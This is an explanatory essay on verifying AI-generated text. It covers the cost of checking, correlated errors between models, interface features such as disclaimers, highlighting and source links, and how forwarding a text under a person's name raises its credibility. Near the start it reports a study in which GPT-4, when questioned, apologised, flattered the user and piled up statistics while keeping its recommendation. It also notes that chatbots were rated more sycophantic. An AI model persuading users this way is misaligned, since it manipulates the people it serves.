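| Sources and arithmetic | 200 | 50 |
| Inferences, omissions and hedges | 20 | 20 |
| Mark the unchecked claims and correct the text | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 240 | 90 |

Five minutes per claim could easily be too little for the riskiest ones, which tend to depend on long documents. At ten minutes each, the shorter check would take 140 minutes.

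### Asking the same model again

A model can reread a memo in seconds, so users may be tempted to let it check the memo for them. The simplest way is to ask the model that wrote the draft whether it is sure.

Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study by researchers at Harvard, MIT and Warwick in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When a consultant questioned the recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support it. When questioned further, it apologised, flattered the consultant and promised transparency, but kept the same conclusion. Its later replies used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport.

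*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244; the 72 may be those who challenged the model. Stephen Downes, who writes about education, criticizes the study because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and because a choice between brands may have no correct answer, in which case defending it isn't an error. The second criticism matters more, because it means the study shows how GPT-4 argued when someone doubted it but is much weaker evidence that it persuaded people to abandon correct answers.

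If the model gives new statistics to support the attendance claim, the analyst has more claims to check. An apology and a retraction wouldn't prove the claim false, because the model may only be responding to her doubt. Walsh passes on the advice to check facts outside the chat.

A fresh session removes the pressure to defend an earlier answer, but the model still has the same training. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) points out that a model which is confidently wrong will be wrong in most of its attempts, so a vote among them returns the error. Repetition may even be a bad sign, since a model can reach the same answer every time by the same shortcut. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which tested six models on clinical decisions, the more consistent a model's answers were, the lower its reasoning scored for faithfulness.

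### Asking a second model

A second model is a better checker the more its mistakes differ from the first model's. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using the two best models is therefore a poor way to get two independent opinions.

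Newer models show the same pattern. Manrique and colleagues found that when models missed a multiple-choice question about Colombian law, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a user can't tell which one is right on a given question.

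Models can also agree with one another more than they agree with people. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified the causes of school students' errors in mathematics tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another, but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus.

*LLMs as a Jury* defends consensus among models if their errors are independent. When several separately trained models each solve a problem once, the wrong votes are split among different answers while the right answer accumulates votes. The disagreement over consensus may come partly from the tasks. A calculation can produce many different wrong answers, while a legal question with four options may have only one attractive wrong answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who consulted another AI tool were more accurate. But the researchers had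 assigned the chatbot its wrong answers, so another tool may have been less likely to repeat them than to repeat a model's natural mistakes.

An example with invented numbers shows how a second model could help check the memo. Suppose the analyst has corrected the two conspicuous errors, leaving 38 true claims and two false ones, and the second model confirms 95 percent of the true claims and half of the false ones. On average it disputes 2.9 claims. About one in three of those is a real error, compared with one in 20 for a claim picked at random, so the disputed claims are well worth checking against a source. But 2.7 percent of the claims it confirms are still false, compared with 5 percent of all 40 claims. MIDAS likewise advises that disagreement deserves investigation and that agreement adds only modest confidence.

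A second model would probably confirm the outdated car figure, since both models may have learned it from the same pages. It would be less likely to repeat an invention such as Port Harlan, but the analyst can spot that without help.

### Automated claim checkers

An automated claim checker splits a text into claims, searches for documents and has a model decide whether the documents support each claim. Giordano and Razniewski used a similar method to grade model statements. Access to documents makes a large difference. For example, the AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* caught nothing until it could look things up.

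Such a checker can establish only whether its documents support a claim. An unsupported claim may be false, or the search may have missed the right page. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* cites an earlier comparison by Kamalloo and colleagues in which automated evaluators struggled to detect hallucinations, though models have improved a great deal since.

Models still have trouble detecting omissions. Madiraju gave four small models worked solutions that lacked a required step and asked whether the answer followed. The models passed between 78 and 99 percent of these solutions. The largest model flagged 29 percent of solutions containing an invented fact but under 5 percent of those with a missing step. Given the question, a model could reasonably pass a solution if the missing step was obvious, and larger models might catch more omissions. But the result gives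 the analyst no reason to rely on a model to find missing qualifications.

A checker is safest when used to find passages. The analyst asks it for the exact sentence and page behind each claim, then searches the source for that sentence and reads it herself. If this cut the time per claim from five minutes to two, a full check of the memo would take 120 minutes instead of 240. The checker should get the question without the memo's answer, for the same reason the analyst should. Some products mark doubtful passages without being asked, which raises separate design questions.

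### When checking costs more than it saves

Suppose the analyst would need five hours to write the memo herself, but only one to prompt the model and edit its draft. If a full check takes another four hours, she saves no time by using the model, and she would have learned more about the subject by writing the memo herself.

More generally, let *W* be the minutes it would take her to write the memo. Editing the draft takes 60 minutes and the fixed parts of the check take 40, so at five minutes per claim the number of claims she can check before the saving is gone is

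*n* = (*W* − 100) / 5

That is all 40 for a memo that would take her five hours to write, 10 for one that would take two and a half hours, and 4 for one that would take two. Short texts on familiar subjects are therefore often quicker to write than to check. *The Decision to Verify* calls it unrealistic to expect users to verify everything, since by one count 88 percent of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain something worth checking.

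The usual reply is that she needn't check everything. If she checks only the ten riskiest claims, the memo takes two and a half hours in all instead of five. This is a good reply when the decision depends on a few claims, as it does here. It is weaker for a drug chart or a contract, where an error in almost any line could do serious harm, so ranking the claims by risk leaves little to skip.

It also compares two different products. If she had written the memo from sources, she would have seen a source for nearly every claim, but the checked draft contains 30 claims that nobody has compared with anything. She saved part of the time by leaving those claims unchecked, and the director bears most of the risk that some are wrong.

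The first ten checks can help her decide whether to stop. If 5 percent of claims were wrong, she would find three or more errors in ten checks only about once in a hundred times. She may well find three in the memo. Three errors would give her good reason to keep checking or to abandon the draft, though she couldn't use them to infer the error rate of the other claims, because risky claims aren't a random sample.

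She can't reach the source for some claims. The report may be unpublished or behind a paywall, or the figure may come from a conversation. More time doesn't help, and neither does a second model that hasn't seen the document. She can ask someone who has access to it, or delete the claim. If the director needs the claim anyway, she should include a note that she couldn't confirm it.

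## How interface design changes what users catch

Chatbot designers can put a warning, coloured words, links or an explanation beside the model's text, or add nothing at all. These features can help users notice a false claim, but they can also change how much of the text users believe overall. A feature helps users tell true claims from false ones only if it widens the gap between how often they accept each.

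### General warnings

Many chatbots display a permanent notice near the text box, such as "AI can make mistakes", which should remind users to check. The notice that Nahar and colleagues tested seems to have made readers slightly better at telling subtle fabrications from genuine answers.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a warning with two other features. Each of 400 Americans answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. About half the advice was wrong.

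One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice followed by a disclaimer with a request to verify it. For a third, the researchers highlighted words the model had been uncertain about. The fourth saw an implicit answer, which was either an argument that pointed to one option without naming it or a calculation without its last step. The table covers the LSAT questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

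| Form of advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With highlighted words | 52% | 38% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% |

All three features made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but only the disclaimer did so without lowering their acceptance of right advice. Bo and colleagues use the ratio of these two acceptance rates to measure how well people tell right advice from wrong. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 and was the only feature with a statistically significant effect on it.

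That result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Its *p*-value was 0.04, and it was one of 36 comparisons. If no feature had any effect, about two of those comparisons would still fall below 0.05 by chance. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars, and no feature significantly improved people's final accuracy on either task.

Participants also saw the disclaimer only four times, in a session that typically lasted ten minutes. Bo and colleagues note that its effect may fade with longer use, as people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unfounded (alarm fatigue). A disclaimer that is the same under every answer also doesn't show the analyst which of her 40 claims to check.

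The wording of a warning affects how people feel about it. Kelley and colleagues asked survey respondents to mark the phrases they liked or disliked in sample messages. People liked instructions such as "Double-check for accuracy!" and "Verify the results" much more than reminders that AI makes mistakes, which most of them already knew. The researchers advise against repeating such reminders to regular users, though newcomers may need them. Some respondents wanted to know how to check, and one asked for suggestions on doing it "quickly and easily".

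A message that people like may not help them catch more errors. Someone could prefer "double-check" because it sounds less gloomy and still not check the answer. Kelley and colleagues gave respondents no errors to find, so their results can't show which wording works better. The disclaimer in the LSAT experiment was an instruction to verify, while Nahar and colleagues' notice was a warning that answers might be inaccurate. Both seem to have had some effect, but neither experiment compared the two wordings.

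### Highlighted words and passages

Highlighting shows readers which parts of an answer to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) explains that a single confidence score for a whole answer is too coarse, because a model's reply to a medical question may be reliable on general facts but doubtful on a detail about listeria. Such scores may also do little to improve people's decisions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which confidence scores brought users' trust closer to the model's reliability but did not improve users' accuracy, because users couldn't tell right outputs from wrong ones with similar scores.

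The simplest highlighters use the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens as it writes. Bo and colleagues coloured a token red if its probability was below about 37 percent and pink if it was between about 37 and 61 percent. These probabilities measure the model's confidence in its next word, which is different from its confidence in a fact. In the memo, the model might have split the probability between "attendance rose" and "attendance increased", so the highlighter would colour a verb that nobody needs to check. It might have given "12 percent" a high probability because many pages gave that figure in 2014, so the outdated claim would stay uncoloured.

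In the LSAT experiment, highlighting lowered acceptance of wrong advice by 18 percentage points and of right advice by 14, although the second drop was not statistically significant. Highlighting seems to have made people warier of the advice in general. They also spent longer on highlighted advice and rated it less accurate and less helpful than the plain version. People who wrongly followed or rejected highlighted advice gained more confidence in their answers than those who chose correctly.

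Highlighting worked better in an experiment where the colours came from a comparison with other information. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (2024) describes this field experiment, in which researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture asked Accenture's business research professionals to write two executive summaries of company profiles within 70 hours. The participants received ChatGPT drafts, could use as much of them as they liked, and were told to consult and cite sources.

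The drafts came in three versions. The first had no highlighting. The second marked possible errors in orange and listed below the draft, in blue, any information from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out. The third also marked in purple any text that was probably right because it matched the prompt, the company's databases or public sources.

| | No highlighting | Errors and omissions | Errors, omissions and probably correct text |
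|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions found | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first summary | – | Not significant | 43% |
| Extra time, second summary | – | Not significant | 61% |

Participants without highlighting missed more errors than those with it, 31 percent more in the first summary and 10 percent more in the second. If these are relative figures, highlighting reduced missed errors by about 24 and 9 percent. The purple highlighting brought no visible gain and added the equivalent of 26 and 37 minutes to a task that would otherwise take an hour.

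The large gain was in catching omissions, which readers otherwise find hardest to notice. But the tool could reveal these omissions only because the missing information was in the prompt, which it could compare with the output. The analyst's prompt doesn't contain the qualifications in a consultant's report, so the same method would not reveal that the memo had left them out.

The highlighter tested in the experiment may also have been better than many real ones, because it was hypothetical and people helped choose what it marked. The article doesn't give the number of participants, so it is hard to tell how precise the percentages are.

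Participants in all three groups gave nearly the same answer when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* reports that Renée Gosline, one of the researchers, sees this kind of result as a sign of overconfidence. But the participants may have judged their own awareness correctly. A highlighter can show someone an error without teaching her to recognise the next one, which would leave her no more aware than a colleague who had worked without it.

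### A highlighter that marks 70 percent of the errors

*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of separate passages, warns that unmarked text may look as though it has been checked. Methods that look for disagreement among several answers to the same question give a false claim their lowest uncertainty scores when the model repeats it every time. The errors a model makes consistently are therefore the most likely to stay unmarked.

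Suppose the analyst receives ten memos like the first draft, with 400 claims in all, 40 of them wrong. A hypothetical highlighter marks 28 of the wrong claims, or 70 percent, and 36 of the 360 correct ones. As in the earlier examples, checking a wrong claim exposes the error 90 percent of the time.

| What the analyst checks | Checks | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, without the highlighter | 400 | 36 | 4 |
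| A random quarter, without the highlighter | 100 | 9 | 31 |
| Only the marked claims | 64 | 25 | 15 |
| The marked claims and a random quarter of the rest | 148 | 28 | 12 |

If she used to check a random quarter of the claims, the highlighter clearly helps even if she now checks only the highlighted claims, because she finds almost three times as many errors with fewer checks. If she used to check every claim, she saves 28 hours over the ten memos, at five minutes a check, but misses 15 errors instead of four.

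The unmarked text is safer than the memos as a whole, with one claim in 28 wrong instead of one in ten. But it is still far from verified, and its 12 errors may be mostly subtle ones like the car figure.

Nobody seems to have measured how often readers stop checking unmarked text. The warning in *SpanUQ* does not come from a test with users. In the Accenture experiment, the researchers planted errors without highlighting them. Results for those errors could have provided an answer, but MIT Sloan Management Review does not report them separately.

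The same highlighter can also lead people to reject correct content. If the analyst is in a hurry and deletes all 64 marked claims, she removes 36 true claims along with 28 false ones. Her memos then contain fewer errors than if she had checked the marked claims, because she might have missed some errors while checking. Deleting them all would look like the better method if we counted only the remaining errors, but the director would be missing 36 facts that he might have needed.

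Other interface features can also lead users to trust errors or reject correct output. Users may take a sentence without a hedge as certain because a nearby sentence has one, and they may take a claim with a link as confirmed without opening the link. A warning can make people discard good advice.

### Linked sources

A link next to a claim should make the claim easier to check, because the reader no longer has to search for a source. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links and explanations together in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Their 308 American participants each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question they saw a response from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. They could open Theta's links but were asked not to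 search the web themselves, and nobody told them whether their answers were right.

| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

When people saw only Theta's answer, they agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so people often already believed the wrong answer.

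Links to sources were the only addition that both lowered agreement with wrong answers, by ten percentage points, and raised agreement with right answers, by six. The increase was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects was.

Participants opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. But links raised their confidence even when Theta was wrong, from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Links may therefore reassure people who never open them.

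The links in this experiment were also better than users can count on getting. They came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and the researchers found that all were real and relevant and tended to be accurate. Even when the answer was wrong, a participant who clicked a link had a good chance of finding the right one. A link to the 2014 page would help the analyst less, because that page confirms the memo's car figure.

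People may click source links even less outside experiments. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of under 1 percent for users who follow the source link in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above some search results. A pilot test in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that statements contradicting their supporting sources are hard to find. Each of 21 people reviewed one response containing such a statement, and only one person identified it. Six identified a different kind of mistake, a recommendation that broke a requirement in their own instructions.

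### Explanations and displayed reasoning

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation to Theta's answers mainly made them more persuasive, although an explanation could help readers catch errors by giving them more to examine. Explanations raised agreement by 11 percentage points when Theta was right and by about five when it was wrong. When Theta was wrong, they also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65 percent to 28 percent.

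Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. At Theta's accuracy of 50 percent, participants answered 48 percent of questions correctly with explanations and 53 percent with sources. If the same rates of agreement held for a model that was right 90 percent of the time, people would answer 72 percent correctly with explanations and 69 percent with sources, because they doubt more right answers when given sources. They would still accept more wrong answers with explanations, so a designer who looks only at users' average accuracy could choose the feature that leads users to miss more errors.

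Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make the share about half. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction than when it didn't or when there was no explanation.

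The contradictions arose naturally in the model's text, and the researchers didn't assign them at random. There were only three, so something else about those questions could explain part of the effect. Kim and colleagues also note that the texts were short and required no special knowledge, and that people might miss a contradiction in a long, technical answer. The researchers think products that find and point out contradictions are promising. Such a product would catch the memo's impossible total but not its car figure.

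Many products also display a model's reasoning, the steps it writes before its answer. Developers train models to write these steps because doing so improves accuracy, but the steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Users often see only a summary by a smaller model or a label such as "analysing". Lack and colleagues argue that this display makes the model look like a careful thinker, so people defer to it as they would to an expert. They recommend actively discouraging people from asking models to give reasons for their answers.

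They argue their case without an experiment of their own, but some evidence supports part of it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites research in which people who saw a single explanation trusted it equally whether or not it was faithful to the model's actual process. The recommendation may still go too far. A reader can use a displayed calculation to find a mistake even if the model got its answer in some other way, as with the population of Brazil.

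Explanations are more likely to help when they make checking easier than doing the work from scratch. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) describes experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues that support this. A paragraph on why free fares help teenagers get to school would only make the mistaken claim about attendance more believable. Asking the model for the page number and exact sentence from the evaluation would either let the analyst settle the question in a minute or show her that the model could not supply them.

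### First-person statements of uncertainty

A model can also express doubt in its own text, with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...". This puts the warning where the reader is already looking and can limit it to one claim. Welzel and Vincent summarise an experiment by Kim and a different group of colleagues, in which people were less likely to accept incorrect answers that expressed uncertainty, though the effect depended on the phrasing. Zheng and colleagues likewise cite evidence that first-person doubt makes people rely less on a model's answers.

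Relying less on a model helps users only if they doubt the right statements. Hedges are informative when they appear only where the model's internal confidence is low, whereas hedging every sentence adds nothing to a general warning. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. But neither this kind of hedging nor highlighting would mark errors that the model makes with high confidence.

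First-person hedges also cause a problem in a document that someone else will sign. If the memo reads "I'm not sure, but about 12 percent of households had no car", the director will take "I" to mean the analyst, so the analyst is likely to delete the phrase. Unless she first checks the figure or hedges it in her own words, this also removes the warning that it may be wrong.

### Steps that make people think before accepting

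A cognitive forcing function is a design step that interrupts users and requires some thought. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis is meant to stop people from acting on their first impression. According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), earlier research by Buçinca and colleagues found that these steps reduced overreliance on AI advice, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating.

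The implicit answer in Bo and colleagues' experiment was a step of this kind, because people had to work out what the advice recommended, which on the jar task meant finishing the calculation. If any move towards the advised number counts as following it, the share of people who followed the advice fell nearly as much for good advice (from 91 to 67 percent) as for bad advice (from 85 to 57 percent). People given the implicit answer also spent almost twice as long on the advice as people who saw the finished number, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate.

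Everyone in that experiment had to give an answer before seeing any advice, which is also a forcing step. The group with plain advice was therefore probably more engaged than someone who opens a chatbot and asks for a memo, so the experiment may have understated the benefit of the other features.

Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing questions in AI-assisted writing, which is closer to the analyst's work. Their 214 participants in Britain and the United States each reviewed five tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying council meeting minutes. For each task, GPT-4o had written a plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

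The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group had to choose a step in the plan and identify an assumption behind it. Another chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both tasks, and the control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then gave written feedback, which the researchers used to judge whether each participant had noticed the error.

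People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty output least often, and those who considered what would happen if a step failed accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was the only significant one in overreliance. The assumptions question could have reduced overreliance, the question about failure could have increased it, or both. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment doesn't establish that looking for assumptions is better than clicking "Proceed". Asking both questions brought no measurable advantage either.

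A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, conflicts with the raw averages. In the adjusted analysis, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of judging the output accurately, though it had the highest average accuracy in the raw data. People were also more accurate on the tasks with errors in the adjusted analysis, but less accurate on them in the raw averages. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had swapped the labels for accurate and inaccurate answers, but the paper doesn't mention such a mistake. Until someone resolves the conflict, this experiment is weak support for any particular question.

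Participants rated the question about a failed step as more helpful than the one about assumptions, although it was associated with worse results. As with warnings, a product team that relied on user preference could easily pick the wrong design. The four groups didn't differ significantly in the overall mental effort they reported, so participants probably didn't prefer the failed-step question just because it took less work.

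Many assistants now ask about a user's preferences before they answer, which should improve the answer but can also make users less careful. Zheng and colleagues tested this effect on 180 people who used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received one sound response and two that each broke a stated requirement.

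Users who had answered the assistant's questions spent less time on the responses and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They felt better understood and more satisfied, although their general trust in the assistant was the same. They were also more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. For example, someone who had said she wanted a professional to install the lock might see that the response respected her wish and overlook that the installer would come too late.

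The analyst could make the same mistake if the model asked whether the memo should focus on cost or education. If she chose education, a paragraph on school attendance would seem right because she had asked for it. A question about the finished memo, such as which source supports the attendance claim, would draw her attention to the evidence instead.

### At the moment of copying or sending

All of these features act while a person reads an answer or decides whether to accept it. None of the experiments tested a feature that appears when someone copies, exports or sends the text. This is an obvious gap, because that moment is the product's last chance to show them an unchecked claim before another person relies on it. In the Accenture experiment, 60 to 80 percent of the content in people's final summaries was identical to ChatGPT's, so a large share of a model's text may reach that point.

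Welzel and Vincent designed an editor that shows writers in real time how much of an AI suggestion they have adopted. They developed it after an experiment in which 47 people completed two writing tasks about a short story. Four students then tried the editor while thinking aloud, and it seemed to make them more aware of what they were reusing. A trial this small can show only that the idea is worth testing. The editor also measures only similarity to the suggestion and doesn't check accuracy, so a writer who rephrased a false claim would lower her score and keep the error.

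When the analyst presses "Copy", the product could use information it already has to list the claims with figures or citations whose sources she has not opened, and offer to take her to the relevant passages. It could also keep links and highlighting attached to the copied text, since a warning at the bottom of a chat window won't be included when she pastes the memo into an email.

The timing that makes such a prompt attractive could also make it fail. The analyst is most likely to see it when her deadline is closest, and if it appears every time she copies a sentence, she will soon dismiss it without reading it. She might also open each source for a second just to clear the list, and the product would then record checks she never made.

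## How passing an answer on adds the sender's credibility

When the analyst pastes the memo into an email, she leaves out the chatbot's name, its warning about mistakes and any colouring of the words. The director sees a memo from a colleague who knows the bus network well. Her sending it gives him a reason to believe its claims that she didn't have, although it doesn't make them any more accurate.

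### What a sender vouches for

Philosophers use the word testimony for anything that people believe on someone else's word, not only for statements in court. In the 2000s, Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman developed one account of testimony, the assurance view, on which telling people something differs from giving them evidence of it. A footprint in a flower bed is evidence that somebody walked there, whatever that person intended. A neighbour who says she walked there also takes responsibility for the truth of what she says, and her listeners can complain to her if it is false.

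A reader may have good reason to rely on a chatbot's output, as he would on a thermometer, but nobody has vouched for it. Ryan argued in 2020 that people can rely on AI systems but can't trust them in the full sense in which they trust each other (cited in Liapis and Panagopoulos, *Technohybridism*, 2026). When the analyst forwards the memo under her own name, she vouches for all 40 claims, whether or not she means to.

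Her covering note could change this. If she writes "This is what ChatGPT gave me", she vouches only that ChatGPT produced the text, which is true. If she writes "Here is the memo you asked for", the director can reasonably assume she also stands behind the car figure.

Critics of the assurance view object that a person's willingness to answer for a claim doesn't make the claim more likely to be true. If the claim about school attendance is wrong, the director can blame the sender, but he has still approved the fares. Her word protects him from that mistake only if people who give their word usually take care first, and he would be guessing that she did.

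In a 2010 paper, Dan Sperber and colleagues called the ways people guard against being misinformed "epistemic vigilance". People can check whether a message's content fits what they already know, or whether its source is competent and means well. The director won't catch the memo's subtle errors by checking its content, because they fit what he knows. He can still check the source, but he sees the analyst as the source rather than the language model.

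Liapis and Panagopoulos use the term provenance laundering for cases where a speaker adopts a machine's wording and listeners judge it as the speaker's own assertion. Listeners then scrutinise the wording only as much as they would scrutinise that speaker, and sometimes even the speaker no longer knows where it came from. Liapis and Panagopoulos add that laundering does not make a claim false. Their paper is conceptual, so it does not estimate how often laundering happens or how much harm it does.

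The director correctly believes that the analyst is honest and knows her subject, so he isn't being careless. But the outdated car figure came from a model, and her honesty did not prevent the error.

She also believes the figure, so she has no lie to hide. Jones and colleagues tested how far people follow an AI assistant that argues for wrong answers, and they also had some people do the arguing. These human persuaders did worst when they argued for false claims that they themselves believed to be false, so something may have revealed their disbelief. The evidence is mixed, though, since in the final conversations human persuaders did no better arguing for their own original answer than against it.

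### The recipient's arithmetic

A short formula shows how much the director's belief depends on his guess about the analyst. Let *p* be the share of claims that are true at the start, *q* the chance that the sender checked a given claim, and *s* the share of false claims that a check removes. A false claim survives unless she checked it and the check worked, so it survives with probability 1 − *qs*. If every true claim survives, then

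P(true given sent) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *qs*))

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 claims in drafts like the memo are false, and that a check removes 90 percent of the false claims it covers. If the director assumes a *q* of 0.9, he expects the sender to check 90 of the false claims and remove 81. That leaves 19 false claims among 919, or about 2 percent. If *q* is really 0.1, she checks ten of the false claims and removes nine, which leaves 91 among 991, or about 9 percent. This is barely better than the model's 10 percent, but because the memo comes from her, the director expects an error rate less than a quarter as high.

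Suppose the director then forwards the memo to the agency's board. The board assumes that he and the analyst each checked it independently with a *q* of 0.9, but *q* is really 0.1 for both.

| | False claims expected | False claims received |
|---|---|---|
| Straight from the model | 10% | 10% |
| After one sender | 2.1% | 9.2% |
| After two senders | 0.4% | 8.4% |

Each sender improves the text slightly, but recipients' trust in it grows much faster. After one sender, false claims are about four times as common as the recipient believes, and after two they are 21 times as common.

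It is generous to assume that the two checks are independent. If both people check only that the 2021 evaluation exists, the director will catch none of the errors that the analyst missed. Then 2 percent of the claims could be false instead of 0.4 percent, even if both people are as diligent as the board believes.

How carefully the director checks also depends on what he thinks she has done. He expects an error rate of 2 percent, at which a five-minute check is worth his time only if an error in the claim would lose him more than about four hours. At the real rate of 9 percent, he should check any claim where an error could lose him more than 54 minutes. He will reasonably skip the claims that fall between those two thresholds and then add his name to them. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite a related argument by Levy, that many bad beliefs are rational responses to a degraded information environment.

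A *q* of 0.9 is invented, but a recipient could plausibly assume it, since most of the Microsoft employees who answered the survey question on co-workers' use of AI expected senders to verify their work.

The recipient may also take the absence of obvious mistakes as a sign that the sender checked the memo, when it shows only that she read it.

### Whether a human name makes a claim more believable

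The formula describes what a recipient should believe given his assumptions, but real people may give a sender's name more or less credit than that. A direct test would show people the same false claim, telling some that it was a chatbot's answer and presenting it to others as a message from a colleague who had relayed it. No such experiment seems to have been published, so the evidence that relaying makes an error more credible is indirect.

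The closest test took place in a large German savings bank. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) offered customers money to invest in personal loans and recorded their first choices. Each customer then received, at random, advice from an AI system alone, advice from a banker who had seen the system's advice and had the final say, or the same banker-and-AI advice labelled "human advice". Customers' final decisions followed the banker-and-AI advice more closely than the AI's own, especially for riskier loans.

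Customers didn't seem to think that the banker had improved the advice. If they had, they should have followed advice labeled as coming from a banker and AI more closely than advice labeled as coming from a banker alone, but they followed both about equally. An additional online experiment suggested that the banker's effect came from emotional trust in the source. Such trust would also make errors more credible when an analyst passes them on, because it doesn't depend on her having done anything to the text.

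But the bankers had changed some of the advice, so customers who heard from the AI alone were judging a somewhat different set of recommendations. The researchers also did not plant any false advice. The bankers' changes left the average quality of the advice intact, and customers who relied on it more ended up better off. Yang and colleagues observe that a human's final say can overcome people's aversion to algorithms "for better or worse". Customers would presumably also be more likely to trust an error if a banker had approved it.

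In the experiments reported in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave 2,280 participants identical medical advice and varied only its supposed author. Participants rated the advice as more reliable and empathetic, and were more willing to follow it, when they were told it came from a human physician than when they were told it came from an AI system or from a physician working with one.

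Reis and colleagues found a penalty for mentioning AI even when a physician was involved, but the bank's customers followed a banker just as closely when they knew about the AI. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026) reviews research with similarly mixed results, in which some patients trusted a physician with AI support as much as one without it, and others trusted the supported physician less. In both the bank and the medical experiment, people preferred advice from a human alone to advice from an AI alone, which is the relevant comparison when a sender leaves the model out of her email.

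The preference may be small. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, participants found advice more credible when it came from a licensed nurse than from either of two AI sources, but whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more. A subtle error usually seems intuitive, so people might believe the memo's car figure whoever gave it to them, and the analyst's name would add little to its credibility.

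Two other results are weaker evidence than they seem. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, mental health clinicians were about as accurate as chance at telling whether an expert or an AI had written a piece of advice, but they rated advice higher when they believed an expert had written it. They may have guessed "expert" because they already liked the advice. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* cites nine studies by Rubin and colleagues, with 6,282 participants, in which identical AI-written replies seemed more empathic and supportive when people thought a human had written them. People can value a human's sympathy more than a machine's without thinking the human is better informed.

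A human sender may not always add credibility. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot, with another person or with nobody. They judged the chatbots to be more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, though also more sycophantic. Donations were similar in all the groups. The chatbots offered more facts and justified their recommendations more often, so participants may have rated them higher because their arguments were better.

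A chatbot can evidently seem more trustworthy than a stranger who makes less effort. But the analyst's director has read her memos for years, and most of them were right, so he has better reason to believe her than anyone has to believe an unknown adviser in an experiment. No one has yet measured how much her record adds to his belief in a false claim.

### What a disclosure label does

A disclosure label returns some of the information that the recipient lost. Experiments on such labels disagree about what readers do with it.

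In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model wrote the message, others read that a human policy expert did, and a third group received no information about the author. On average, the messages raised support for the policy by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The labels did not significantly change this increase, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

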